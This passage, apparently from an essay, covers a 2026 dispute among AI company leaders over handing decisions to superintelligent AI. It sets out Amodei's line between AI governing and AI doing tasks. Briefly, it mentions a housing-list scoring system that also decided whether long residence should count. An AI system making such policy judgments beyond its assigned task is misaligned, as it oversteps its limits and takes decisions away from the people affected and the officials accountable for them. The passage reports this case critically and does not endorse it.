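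On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, relied on unnamed sources for opinion inside the company but could cite the public record for the views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had told The New York Times that we would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. A common argument for handing over decisions is that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

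On the other side, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it carry out a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared the first to autocracy, which he thinks would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting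 on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

The two sides are closer than they sound in the exchange. Both say that people should stay in control, and both sell systems that take over more and more work. The line between governing and doing a task is sensible, but the town's housing list shows how easily a system can cross it. The system that rescored the applications added up the points, which is a task, but it also decided whether twelve years in the town should count for anything, which is governing.

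In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Such limits might prevent some kinds of handover, but they wouldn't have helped Kadetsky, who lost her grant in a review that relied on a 2025 chatbot and two officials who hadn't read her application.
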